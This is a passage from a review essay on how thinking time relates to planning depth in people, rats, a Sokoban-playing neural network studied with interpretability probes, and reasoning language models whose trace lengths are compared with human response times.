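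The time to the first move also includes all the planning only if people finish planning before they start. Someone who makes an obvious first move and plans the rest along the way will have a short time on a deep puzzle. According to *Two Markov solution process models for the assessment of planning*, most research with tower tasks scores accuracy, and fewer studies measure time or separate the time before the first move from the time after it. Tower puzzles therefore provide less evidence about thinking time than their popularity suggests.

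Kaplan, Tauste Campo and colleagues (2018), in *Human hippocampal theta oscillations reflect sequential dependencies during spatial planning*, used mazes that varied depth separately from how similar the options were in length. People saw a new maze from above for 3.25 seconds and looked for the shortest route to a goal. Shallow mazes had one junction and two routes. Deep mazes had a second junction along each branch, and so four routes. One junction on the shortest route then lit up, and people had 1.5 seconds to indicate which way they would go there. The two paths from a junction differed in length by 2, 4 or 6 squares, and the deep mazes included every combination of these differences at the first and second junctions.

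Twenty-nine people had earlier done the same task in an MRI scanner. They took 440 milliseconds on average to answer in shallow mazes and 545 in deep ones, an increase of 105 milliseconds for one extra junction. They were about equally accurate in both (83% and 85%). In the shallow mazes, they were faster and more accurate when one route was much shorter than the other. But the differences in route length covered the same range in deep mazes, so they are unlikely to explain the whole increase in response time. The number of routes is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it doubled whenever depth increased.

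The slope is also a poor measure of planning time because everyone had the same 3.25 seconds to plan. Answers about the second junction took 671 milliseconds. If the two junctions came up equally often, answers about the first took about 420 milliseconds, slightly less than in the shallow mazes. The extra time would then come entirely from questions about the second junction, where people had to recall a later part of the route and orient themselves in the middle of the maze.

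The brain scans are better evidence that people looked ahead. While people studied a deep maze, several frontal regions were more active if the two paths from the second junction were close in length, even though people did not yet know which junction they would be asked about. Communication between the hippocampus and part of the medial prefrontal cortex also seemed to increase in deep mazes, and it was stronger before correct answers than before wrong ones.

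Kaplan and colleagues then measured the theta rhythm in 22 people with sensors outside the head, and in one epilepsy patient with electrodes in the hippocampus. The stronger the rhythm while people studied the maze, the faster they answered afterwards. The rhythm rose most when the first choice was easy and the second was hard. Greater alertness on some trials might explain both the stronger rhythm and the faster answers, but the result also fits people finishing their planning before the question appeared, in which case more planning would shorten the measured latency.

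### Fitting a search model to people's moves

Another approach is to first infer from people's moves how far ahead they look, and then examine their timing. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) did this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, using a version of noughts and crosses on a 4-by-9 board where the first player to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, too many for players to memorise, but it is simple enough to model.

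Their model scores a position by counting patterns, such as two or three pieces in a row with room to complete four in a row, and giving each pattern a weight. It then searches ahead from the most promising moves. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model scores White's replies to the better move, and one of them leaves Black with only 0.3. It lowers the move's score to 0.3, because White can be expected to play that reply, and turns to the move that scored 1.8. It keeps extending whichever line currently looks best for both players and drops moves that score far below the best one. After each round, it stops with a fixed probability. To reproduce human mistakes, it also leaves out some patterns at random and adds noise to its scores.

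The model has ten adjustable numbers, including the weights, the stopping probability and the rate at which it overlooks patterns. To fit it to one person, the researchers ran it many times on part of that person's data and looked for the settings that made the person's actual moves most likely. They then tested these settings on the rest of the data. For 40 people playing one another, the model predicted 41% of the moves in the test data. Versions without the search predicted less well. In one position, the move that looked best without search lost the game, and a player could find the move that led to a draw only by following a forced sequence of ten moves.

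Van Opheusden and colleagues next tested the model on response times. They kept the settings estimated from the moves and added a rule that ends the search once further rounds are unlikely to change the choice. They then used the tree of moves the model built in each position to predict how long the person would think there. The average correlation with people's actual times was 0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the variation.

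This is stronger evidence for search than a steep slope would be, even though the number may seem low. Almost anything that gets harder with depth can produce a slope, including an accumulator whose evidence gets weaker. Here, the researchers inferred a search process from a person's moves, and the same process also had to predict which of about 137 positions would make that person slow. If the model matched the moves without capturing how the person chose them, there would be no particular reason to expect it to predict the times as well.

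In a further test, the squares that ten players looked at correlated with the squares the model's search covered, at 0.54 on average. The correlation was strongest for the next move or so but remained detectable up to seven moves ahead. Unlike response times, eye movements give some indication of what people were considering.

Under the added stopping rule, the search runs longer when the leading moves are close in value. Close options also slow down a system that only adds up stored values, so the timing result doesn't show how much look-ahead contributes. Measuring that would require comparing the model's predictions with predictions from closeness alone. The researchers also could not estimate every part of the stopping rule from the choices, because they could not infer from the moves how readily a person stops.

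In another experiment, van Opheusden and colleagues had thirty people play with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, which varied at random from game to game. The estimated planning depth rose by 0.042 moves for each extra second allowed, or about 0.6 of a move between the shortest and longest limits. Because the limits were random, this is good evidence that more time makes people search further. The extra time did not make them play better, though. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit.

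### When more thinking is worth the time

The players in that experiment used only a fraction of the time they had. People decide how long to think, and a sensible decision depends on the likely gain from further thought as well as the depth of the problem. Keramati and colleagues built the same trade-off into their model of rats, in which the simulated rats deliberate only when the expected gain exceeds the loss from the delay.

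Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this idea on 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. They used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much a player would gain by thinking in each position. A search one move deep stood in for a player's first impression. A search 15 moves deep, counting both sides' moves, stood in for the truth, since Stockfish plays above grandmaster level at that depth. The benefit of computation is then

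benefit = *U*(best move after the deep search) − *U*(best move after the shallow search),

where *U* is the chance of winning after a move, according to the deep search. When both searches pick the same move, the benefit is zero, however complicated the position is.

In one of their examples, the shallow search recommends taking a pawn with the queen. The deep search finds that White could then sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, and that Black can prevent this by offering to exchange queens instead. Thinking has a large benefit here because a player who follows the first impression loses. In another example, capturing with a rook is the best move at both depths, so thinking longer has no benefit.

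Players took longer when the benefit was larger at all 11 time settings. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4 (40 percentage points of winning chance), the average move took about 0.67 seconds longer in games where each player had 60 seconds in total, and about 6.7 seconds longer in games with 600. Both increases were about 1.1% of the starting time. The relation was modestly stronger in better players.

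A player cannot know the exact benefit of a search without doing it, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit: how much better the best move after a search would be, on average, than the current favourite. They treated the value of each candidate move as uncertain. If two moves each seem to give a 50% chance of winning, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 10 points, searching would raise the chance of winning by 5.6 points on average. If one of the moves seems to give 70% instead, the gain falls to 0.5 points, because the search would rarely change the choice. The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did, and it predicted them even in positions where thinking gained nothing because the first impression was correct.

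The expected benefit of thinking is highest when uncertain options are close in value, so this measure is still confounded with closeness. Russek and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Sunde and colleagues that linked professional players' thinking times to the gap between the best and second-best moves. The two explanations make different predictions when a player knows that the moves are equally good. More thinking gains nothing then, so a player who weighs the benefit of thinking against the time it takes should choose quickly, while a simple accumulator with fixed bounds would take longest.

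Thinking also uses up time on the clock, and Russek and colleagues calculated from the games how much this lowers a player's chance of winning. Each additional second lowers it by more than the one before, and a long think lowers it more when little time is left. A player who balanced this loss against the benefit of thinking would think longer as the benefit grew, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and people did the same. Such a player would also move faster and faster as time ran out, but people were slowest with a middling amount left, perhaps because they had memorised their opening moves. Russek and colleagues acknowledge that thinking times can level off for other reasons, such as a general tendency for response times to rise with the logarithm of the number of options. They do not specify how players decide when to stop thinking.

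This choice weakens the link between problem depth and thinking time, as an invented example shows. Suppose a player takes 1 second to look ahead each move, and each second lowers the player's chance of winning by 1 percentage point. The player searches only if the search is expected to raise that chance by more than the time spent lowers it.

| Position | Depth | Cost of searching | Expected gain | Time spent |
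|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recapture that is almost certainly right | 5 | 5 points | 1 point | 0 s |
| A game that is lost whatever the player does | 5 | 5 points | 0.5 points | 0 s |
| A natural move that may allow a forced checkmate | 5 | 5 points | 15 points | 5 s |
| A natural move that may lose a piece | 2 | 2 points | 10 points | 2 s |

The average time falls slightly, from 2 seconds at depth 2 to 1.7 seconds at depth 5. A researcher might conclude from this that the player does not search, although the player searches whenever it is worthwhile. An experimenter can reduce this problem by offering the same reward for a correct solution at every depth. People may still give up early on puzzles that seem too hard, which would also flatten the curve of time against depth.

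Brain recordings also suggest that people plan selectively. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that rapid replay of possible future paths before a choice was stronger when planning was more beneficial. After people learned the outcome, replay favoured paths they had visited less recently, which the researchers interpret as a way of preserving memories. Both the timing and the content of replay therefore matter in deciding whether it is part of a search.

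### An agent that learns when to pause

Russek and colleagues worked out when thinking is worthwhile, but did not model how anyone learns to recognise those moments. Jensen and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise them and compared its pauses with people's. Their 94 participants moved through mazes on a 4-by-4 grid, where leaving one edge meant reappearing at the opposite one. They had 20 seconds in each maze. They first had to find a hidden reward, and each time they reached it, they were moved to a random location and had to return to it.

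Jensen and colleagues estimated how long people took just to see the maze and press a key by adding mazes in which the screen showed the best path, so nobody had to plan. They used those times to work out how much of each ordinary response was thinking. People thought for longer when they were further from the reward (a correlation of 0.27) and before the first move from a new spot.

Imagining a route took the network less than a third as long as making a real move. The network was trained to collect as many rewards as possible in the 20 seconds, so it had to learn when imagining a route was worth the time. After eight million training mazes, it did so on about 30% of its steps, mostly far from the reward and early in each attempt, much as people did.

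An imagined route that reached the reward made the network more likely to take the first step of that route, and one that missed made it less likely. When the researchers prevented the network from imagining routes, or moved these episodes to random times, it collected fewer rewards. When they made it imagine more routes before setting off, it needed fewer moves to reach the reward, and this improvement continued up to at least 15 routes. Most of the improvement disappeared if the network ran for the same number of extra steps but did not receive the results, so the information in the imagined routes mattered more than the extra processing. This control is hard to run on people because researchers cannot let someone think and then withhold the results.

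The evidence that people do the same is weaker. When the network faced the same positions as people, their thinking time correlated at 0.19 with its tendency to imagine a route, less than it correlated with distance alone. After Jensen and colleagues accounted for distance, the correlation was 0.07, which explains about half a percent of the variation. Most of the resemblance arises because both people and the network pause more when they are far away. The network's pauses also do not always involve comparing routes. It was less likely to imagine another route after one that reached the reward, so during a short pause it could have found one good plan, which it then followed.

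Jensen and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from rats in a similar maze. The rats did not stay longer at one reward site when the next goal was further away. They had to eat and then wait 5 to 15 seconds before the next reward became available, so they could have planned without losing time. When a rat's place cells traced a route while it stood still, the rat was more likely to take the first step of that route if the route reached the goal. This is only a correlation, but it shows how rats could search without depth affecting how long they wait.

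People may also plan before the timed part of a decision begins. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* reports a brain-imaging experiment in which people learned where their first choices led, and later learned that the rewards at the second stage had changed. To revise their first choice, they had to combine these two pieces of knowledge. The scans showed signs that people reactivated the first stage during rest, although the method is too slow to show whether they replayed whole sequences.

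### Practice, speed and depth

Keramati and colleagues explained the decline in pausing after long training as a shift from search to habit. The network that Jensen and colleagues trained changed in a similar way, simulating fewer routes as its immediate responses improved over training. Smaller networks often relied on simulated routes more than larger ones, which suggests that limited capacity is another reason to pause.

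But practice can also lead people to search deeper while playing faster. Van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play four-in-a-row against computer opponents over five sessions. Estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in total, yet people played slightly faster in the later sessions. Their ratings rose by about 90 points. On the scale used in chess, a 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%. The researchers attribute 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Planning depth also increased among 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games on a phone app, and slower play did not explain that increase either.

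This can happen if practice makes each step of the search faster. Suppose a beginner considers 2 positions a second and thinks for 10 seconds, while an experienced player considers 4 a second and thinks for 8. The experienced player answers 20% sooner but considers 32 positions instead of 20. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experienced players can search faster because they recognise important patterns more easily. They asked people to look at a board for 10 seconds and then rebuild it from memory. In one example, experienced players reproduced a row of three pieces correctly 84% of the time, compared with 42% for people who had never played.

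The estimates of depth depend on the model, however. Its estimates of four to six moves ahead are higher than people report and higher than some earlier studies found. One reason is that the basic model often continues to search after its choice has settled. Adding the rule that stops it sooner lowers the estimates, but they still increase with practice. A more serious possibility is that experienced players learn patterns the model does not include. Someone who recognises a winning arrangement may choose the same move as someone who works it out, so the increase in estimated depth could reflect better stored responses rather than deeper search. Van Opheusden and colleagues found the increase with 22 versions of the model and have no evidence that missing patterns explain it, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

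Devaluation could help separate these explanations. An experimenter could let people practise until they were fast and then change what counts as a win, for instance by no longer counting four in a diagonal. Players who search could adjust to the new rule on their next move, perhaps after a longer pause, while players who rely on stored responses should keep building diagonals for a while, however fast they move.

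## Networks that play better when given extra steps

Researchers can control an artificial neural network's thinking time far more precisely than a person's. They can give a trained network an exact number of extra steps on the same problem, read its plan as it forms, and change the plan to see whether the moves change too. Much of this work concerns a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make a level unsolvable.

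### A network built without a planner

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, designed the network and trained it on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares. Its core has three layers, each with a set of units for every square of the board, connected to the units for neighbouring squares. Before each move, the network runs the three layers in order three times, for nine consecutive layers of computation. The activity carries over to the next move, so the network can continue an unfinished calculation.

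In training, the network received points for placing boxes and finishing levels, and lost a little for every step. Nobody gave it the rules of the game or a search procedure, and the training did not require it to predict the effects of its moves. After a billion steps of play, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set.

Guez and colleagues used behaviour to judge whether such a network plans. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They looked for three abilities: coping with unfamiliar situations, learning from limited data and making good use of extra thinking time. To test the last, they made the trained network wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level while it repeatedly received the same picture of the board. It then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A simpler network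 that had memory but no grid-like layout did not improve.

This is good evidence that the network spreads its computation over several steps, but it does not show whether the computation compares alternatives. The gain may also be larger than it would be on typical levels. Guez and colleagues built the medium set from levels that a smaller network, whose memory they wiped at every step, could not solve in ten attempts. The set therefore favours levels where carrying a calculation over from one step to the next helps.

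### What happens during the extra steps

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network of the same design and found a similar gain. With six thinking steps, it solved 4.7% more medium levels, but success dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels that needed more thinking steps also had longer optimal solutions on average. The network played better with extra steps, unlike the four-in-a-row players whom van Opheusden and colleagues gave more time.

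The extra steps seem to help mainly by preventing hasty moves. On levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but not without them, the network without the steps pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. That push earns points at once but can block the way for another box. In one level, the network without thinking steps moved box C first and then pushed box A, which cut box B off from its target. With thinking steps, it delivered A first and solved the level.

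To see what changed inside the network, Taufeeque and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained to read specific information from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions form routes from boxes to targets, which Taufeeque and colleagues treat as the network's plan. The probe correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. Over the thinking steps, the routes grew longer and agreed better with what the network later did. The network also solved more levels, which suggests that its plans were improving, since agreement alone could mean that it was settling on a plan, good or bad.

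More steps do not always help. The network solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more, while another level needed 128. Its training never included long waits, which may be why very long ones sometimes make it play worse.

The number of steps a network needs also depends on how much it computes in each one. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban networks with different numbers of layers. A four-layer network starts with more complete plans, and a two-layer network catches up over the next few steps. Someone who counted only steps could mistake the two-layer network for the more thorough planner. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network with no memory between moves. It builds a long plan within a single step and starts over at the next, so thinking steps cannot improve it. A network that gains nothing from extra time may therefore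 still have a plan.

### Walking in circles

The original network had no option to stand still, but early in a level it sometimes delayed by walking the player in a circle without touching a box. This leaves the board unchanged and loses points at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 circles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They suspected that training had favoured circles because they postpone irreversible pushes while the network is still forming its plan.

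If so, plans should be poor when a circle begins and should improve during it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on hard levels by pairing each step of a circle with an ordinary step at the same point in another level. They measured the plan's accuracy with F1, a score that falls when the probe misses moves or predicts moves that never happen.

| | Circles | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the plan at the start (F1) | 51% | 68% |
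| Gain in accuracy per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.0 squares | 1.4 squares |

The low accuracy at the start fits the explanation well. The faster improvement is weaker evidence, because a poor plan has more room to improve. A plan at 51% is 49 points short of perfect and one at 68% is 32 points short, and in both cases the network closes about 2% of the gap per step. Planning may therefore be no faster during a circle, but the circle would still be useful because it gives the network more steps before it has to push anything.

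Better evidence comes from experiments that replaced the circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced six thinking steps at the start of each level, about 75% of the circles in the first five steps disappeared. They also made the network stand still when it was about to begin a circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves it had originally made after the circle, for 30 steps or more, as long as a typical solution to an easier level. So walking in circles usually contributed little beyond the time it took.

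Some circles could come from a change of plan rather than a delay. In a test level with two equally good routes, the player took three steps to the right, returned to the start and went left, which counts as a circle. Thinking steps could remove such circles too, by letting the network settle on a route before it moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues helped separate the two causes by training new networks that could stand still, with a penalty no larger than the one for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more the networks did it instead of walking, while the total number of steps spent in circles or standing still stayed roughly constant. Changes of plan would not produce this pattern, because a player that sets off in one direction and comes back has to walk. They conclude that most circles serve to delay and that a few may be accidental. They left out circles after the last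 box was in place, because the network also walks in circles until time runs out when it has made a level unsolvable.

Like a rat's pause at a fork, these circles take time and tend to occur before the system has settled on what to do. A rat might pause to gather more information or to average out noise in its perception, but neither explanation applies to the network, which receives an exact picture of the whole board at the first step. The extra time must go into further processing of information the network already has.

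An experimenter could adapt the experiment with forced thinking steps to rats by holding a rat for a few seconds before it reaches the fork and seeing whether it then hesitates less. The nearest existing result is from Papale, Zielinski and colleagues, whose rats showed less vicarious trial and error at the next choices after producing more ripples at the feeder. If rats hesitate to plan, a forced wait should remove some of the hesitation, as it did in the network. The wait should make less difference if they pause to look at the arms, provided they cannot see the arms while they wait.

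### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues studied a similar network at about the same time. Because a probe might learn to compute part of the puzzle's solution itself, they checked that their probes were detecting something the network had already computed. They trained some probes on the network's activity and others on the picture of the board, giving both a 3-by-3 patch of squares. For each direction a box might move, the probes trained on the activity scored above 90%, compared with roughly 40% for those trained on the board.

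A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To test whether the plan guides the moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the network's activity so that it represented the player or a box as never using the short route and setting off along the long one. When they changed the player's route, the network took the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which of its three layers they altered. When they changed a box's route, the network pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81% of levels. Random changes of similar size succeeded in only about 30% of levels for the player and 4% to 32% for the box.

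Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of this test on standard difficult levels. They tried to change the direction of individual pushes and succeeded about half the time, or 82% of the time if success in any of the three other directions counted. The network seemed to resist changes that would have left a box stuck. When they imposed a poor plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. The plan therefore affects the moves, and the network keeps revising it.

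Bush and colleagues also observed plans as they formed. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, and joined in the middle. The first version of a plan was sometimes wrong. In one level, the plan initially sent a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the player from reaching another box and its target. A few rounds of computation later, the plan had changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. Bush and colleagues compare the process to a parallel search from both ends.

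Bush and colleagues also changed the board during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in some levels but kept the longer route in others. They suggest that the network treats some routes as finished and stops looking for better ones. This behaviour resembles stopping at the first workable plan more than comparing all the options.

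### Corridors of different lengths

Bush and colleagues then tested directly whether deeper problems need more thinking steps. They built levels in which a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target, the obvious first move, blocks the corridor, so the player has to move that box out of the way first. They made versions of each level with four different corridor lengths and counted how many thinking steps the network needed to solve at least half of the levels.

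| Length of corridor | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

Every four extra squares of corridor required one more thinking step. On levels with the longest corridors, the network failed every one when given no thinking steps and solved them all when given five. The probes suggest this was because the planned path grew backward from the far end of the corridor, and the network changed its plan for the near box when the path reached the entrance.

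This is a much cleaner depth effect than the ones in people. The longer corridors added distance without adding routes to choose between, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' deeper mazes had twice as many routes. But because a corridor has only one way through, the test provides little evidence of search. A system that extends a single path at a constant speed would produce the same straight line. The same problem arises with the rat that recalls a memorised route one turn at a time.

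Dead-end side passages could make the test more informative. Each one should add to the number of steps the network needs if it explores routes one after another, but should make little difference if it explores them all at once. A network that follows a single path and repairs it would slow down only in levels where it starts along the wrong passage.

### One plan or several

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. One of their two main reasons came from comparing the network with A\*, a standard search program. A\* keeps a list of positions it could explore and always takes the one with the lowest total of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. The number of positions it explores before finding a solution measures how hard the level is for A\*. This number was at most weakly related to how many thinking steps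 the network needed.

Their second reason was that when they probed the network square by square, they found no sign that it gave separate values to competing routes. A probe could read the network's estimate of its total future reward almost perfectly, but the probe probably did so by counting the squares the player would step on.

The comparison with A\* is weak evidence against search. A\* explores one position at a time, while the network updates every square of the board at once. The network's number of thinking steps correlated with the length of the solution, but barely with the number of positions A\* explored. A parallel search, like the wave in the forking maze, could easily produce this pattern, and so could a network that extends one plan and repairs it. The failure to find values in the network is a better reason to doubt that it searches, although a simple probe can miss information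 stored in a complicated form.

Counting steps could not settle the disagreement, because the rival explanations predict similar timing. More useful evidence came from the connections inside the network.

### How the connections build a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the network produces its plan. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one value for every square of the board. In many channels, a high value at a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction, so the researchers could read the plan without a probe. Of the 96 channels, 59 carry the plan. Erasing what those 59 had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 58%, while erasing what the other 37 had stored lowered it by only 11%.

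A plan forms in four overlapping stages:

1. Connections from the picture of the board start short pieces of path at boxes and targets.
2. Other connections lengthen each piece square by square. The connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it cannot continue.
3. Walls produce negative values. These spread back along a path that has run into a wall and weaken it, so that another path can grow.
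4. When two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues tested the third stage by making the negative values at a wall positive. In their main example, the network then kept the bad path, and its plan went straight through the wall. Across many other cases, the same change stopped a path from weakening 85% of the time in channels for distant moves and 49% of the time in channels for moves about to happen. They tested the fourth stage in a level with two equally good routes. Normally, both routes appeared at first and one soon eliminated the other. When they cut the connections responsible for this, both routes stayed active.

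This is the evidence of competing plans that the 2024 paper lacked. It is less clear whether the network evaluates the plans. It usually takes the shorter route, but only because that route is completed first. Suppose two routes of 6 and 10 squares each grow by one square from both ends in every round. The shorter one joins up after 3 rounds and starts to suppress the other, which would have needed 5. To test this, the researchers built a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares and started the network with both plans two squares short of the target. The network took the 13-square route because the activity along it was stronger when it reached the target. These channels do not seem to represent the length of a route.

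The answer therefore depends on how strictly one reads the definition of search.

| What search requires | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Generate several complete or partial plans | Grows several pieces of path at once and can briefly hold two routes for the same box |
| Evaluate their predicted outcomes | Weakens routes that run into walls and supports routes that start from targets |
| Select the plan with the highest value | Keeps the route with the strongest activity, which is usually the shortest |

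The network searches, at least when it chooses a route for one box, if "value" can mean strength of activity. It does not search if the term requires an estimate of how good each plan's result would be, because it can choose a route almost twice as long as another. By the broader definition that Bush and colleagues use, it plans in either case. Letting "value" mean strength of activity seems more reasonable here. Many ordinary search programs also stop at the first solution they find, and the network does reject routes because of where they lead.

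That conclusion covers only part of the game. Much of the difficulty in Sokoban comes from ordering the pushes, since a box delivered too early can block the others. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues cannot yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Nobody has shown that it holds two complete solutions and compares them. The researchers examined one network in detail and found similar connections in four others of the same design, but a network of a different design might learn a different method.

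The researchers nevertheless call the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that searches for ways to achieve its own objective. They argue that the network's objective differs slightly from the training objective, which penalised every step. The network's path activity reflects whether a route connects, and the network favours short routes only as a side effect of how paths grow. The difference is harmless in ordinary levels and appeared only because the researchers set up the two routes artificially.

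With this kind of competition, measuring only time would also miss much of the search. In the example with routes of 6 and 10 squares, the network needs 3 rounds whether or not the longer route exists, and adding five more routes of 10 squares would not change that. A researcher could infer something about the length of the winning route from the number of steps, but almost nothing about how many other routes the network considered.

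### Running a network for longer than in training

A network that has learned a general method should be able to solve problems larger than any it trained on, given enough steps. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the last part of the Sokoban network, which works only on boards of the original size, with simple probes. The modified network solved some levels three to four times as large as those it had trained on. On most collections of levels, two to four thinking steps helped somewhat, but additional steps gave no further benefit.

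The network's mechanism also limits how much extra time helps. On levels with one long zigzag path, the network succeeded on boards up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it received. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later found that the plan fades as it gets longer. When they made the connections that maintain and extend it 1.2 times as strong, the network solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. So the network had a general method for long paths, but its original connections were too weak to carry a plan across the larger boards. A researcher who had only added steps might have concluded that it had no such method.

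In 2022, Arpit Bansal and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, on small mazes and then ran them for more rounds on larger ones. The networks solved mazes well beyond the size they had trained on, which researchers took as evidence that the networks had learned an algorithm. Running a network for too long made its answer worse, a problem Bansal and colleagues called overthinking. They reduced it by giving the network the maze again in every round and by changing the training so that it did not depend on a fixed number of rounds.

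In 2024, Brandon Knutson and colleagues objected that this ability was less general than it appeared, because networks that could handle larger mazes failed when the mazes became harder in other ways. Taufeeque and colleagues summarise the objection as a claim that such networks do not implement correct algorithms.

An algorithm may solve mazes correctly and need more rounds on larger ones without doing any search. Suppose that in every round a network blocks each open square that has only one open neighbour, except for the start and the goal. In a maze without loops, this fills in every dead end and leaves only the solution. A dead end of 20 squares takes 20 rounds to fill, so larger mazes usually need more time, and stopping early leaves the maze unsolved. The method never represents a route as a possible plan or compares it with another. It also fails in mazes with loops, because it leaves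 both ways around a loop open and cannot choose between them. To rule out this method, an experimenter would therefore need to test the network on mazes with more than one route from the start to the goal.

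## Length of written reasoning in language models

In the Sokoban experiments, researchers chose how many extra steps the network took. A reasoning model, a language model that writes out its working before it answers, stops on its own. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces a marker that closes the reasoning trace. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which makes whatever led to a correct answer more likely next time. The length of a trace can therefore vary between problems without anyone specifying it. Researchers have asked whether trace length varies as human thinking time does.

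### Tokens and seconds

A language model produces each token with one forward pass, which runs the input through a fixed number of layers. The new token is added to the input for the next pass, so later steps can use results the model has written down. A reasoning trace of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes in series, which is why researchers treat its length as the model's response time.

Processing time would be a poor measure of a model's deliberation. Andrea de Varda, a researcher at MIT, explains in MIT News' *The cost of thinking* that it depends more on the computer hardware than on the effort a model puts into a problem. When the hardware and the model stay the same, time and the number of tokens written nearly agree. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports an almost perfectly linear relation between the two in one such system. Input length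 made no significant difference, because a model can process its input in parallel but has to write its output one token at a time.

A person's response time includes reading the question and pressing a key, which a token count leaves out. But token counts are hard to compare across models, because models divide words into tokens differently. Every token also counts the same, whether it completes a calculation or only fills out a sentence.

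### The match with human response times

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared people with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on seven tasks. These were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning (drawing conclusions from a chain of comparisons), intuitive judgements about everyday situations, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) reused all the tasks except ARC and list human samples ranging from 24 people for the syllogisms to 310 for relational reasoning.

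Within a task, problems that took people longer also tended to produce longer traces. The average correlation was 0.57, which corresponds to about a third of the variation between problems. The correlation between the averages for whole tasks was 0.97, but it is based on only seven points. Arithmetic was the least demanding task and ARC the most for both people and the model, and a few widely separated tasks can produce a very high correlation even if the correlation within each task is weak. Five other open-weight models gave similar results.

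Question length could explain part of the match between human times and trace lengths, since people take longer to read longer questions and models may write more about them. If human times and trace lengths each correlated at 0.67 with question length, and nothing else linked them, they would still correlate with each other at about 0.45 (0.67 × 0.67).

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) compared human response times with the length of reasoning models' traces. In an online experiment, 120 people read the beginning and end of a very short story and chose the better of two explanations for what had happened in between. Each person saw 40 of the 160 stories. Item length correlated at 0.67 with human response time. After Arthur controlled for item length, the correlation between response time and trace length ranged from 0.23 to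 0.55 across seven reasoning models. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.33, which accounts for about 11% of the remaining variation.

Arthur also tested DeepSeek-V3, a model without special training for reasoning, by asking it to think step by step. Its correlation was 0.20, which was not statistically significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's. Some of the match may therefore come from ordinary text generation. A single trace is also a noisy measurement. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, with random variation in wording, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

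Arthur considers this task better evidence of search than logic problems are. A model might have learned to write long traces for certain forms of syllogism, but nothing in the form of these stories shows how hard they are. But the model could be responding to how closely matched the two explanations are, and closely matched options also slow down a system that only accumulates evidence.

Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, directly varied how close the two options were. In the study, 1,854 people and six reasoning models saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to break a hate-speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, so that the slur could not settle the choice, people took 31% longer and the models' traces were 51% to 306% longer. Summaries of one model's traces also mentioned secondary details, such as replies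 and likes, more often in these cases. The extra length seems to come from weighing more features of the two posts. The choice has only one step, so this does not require looking further ahead.

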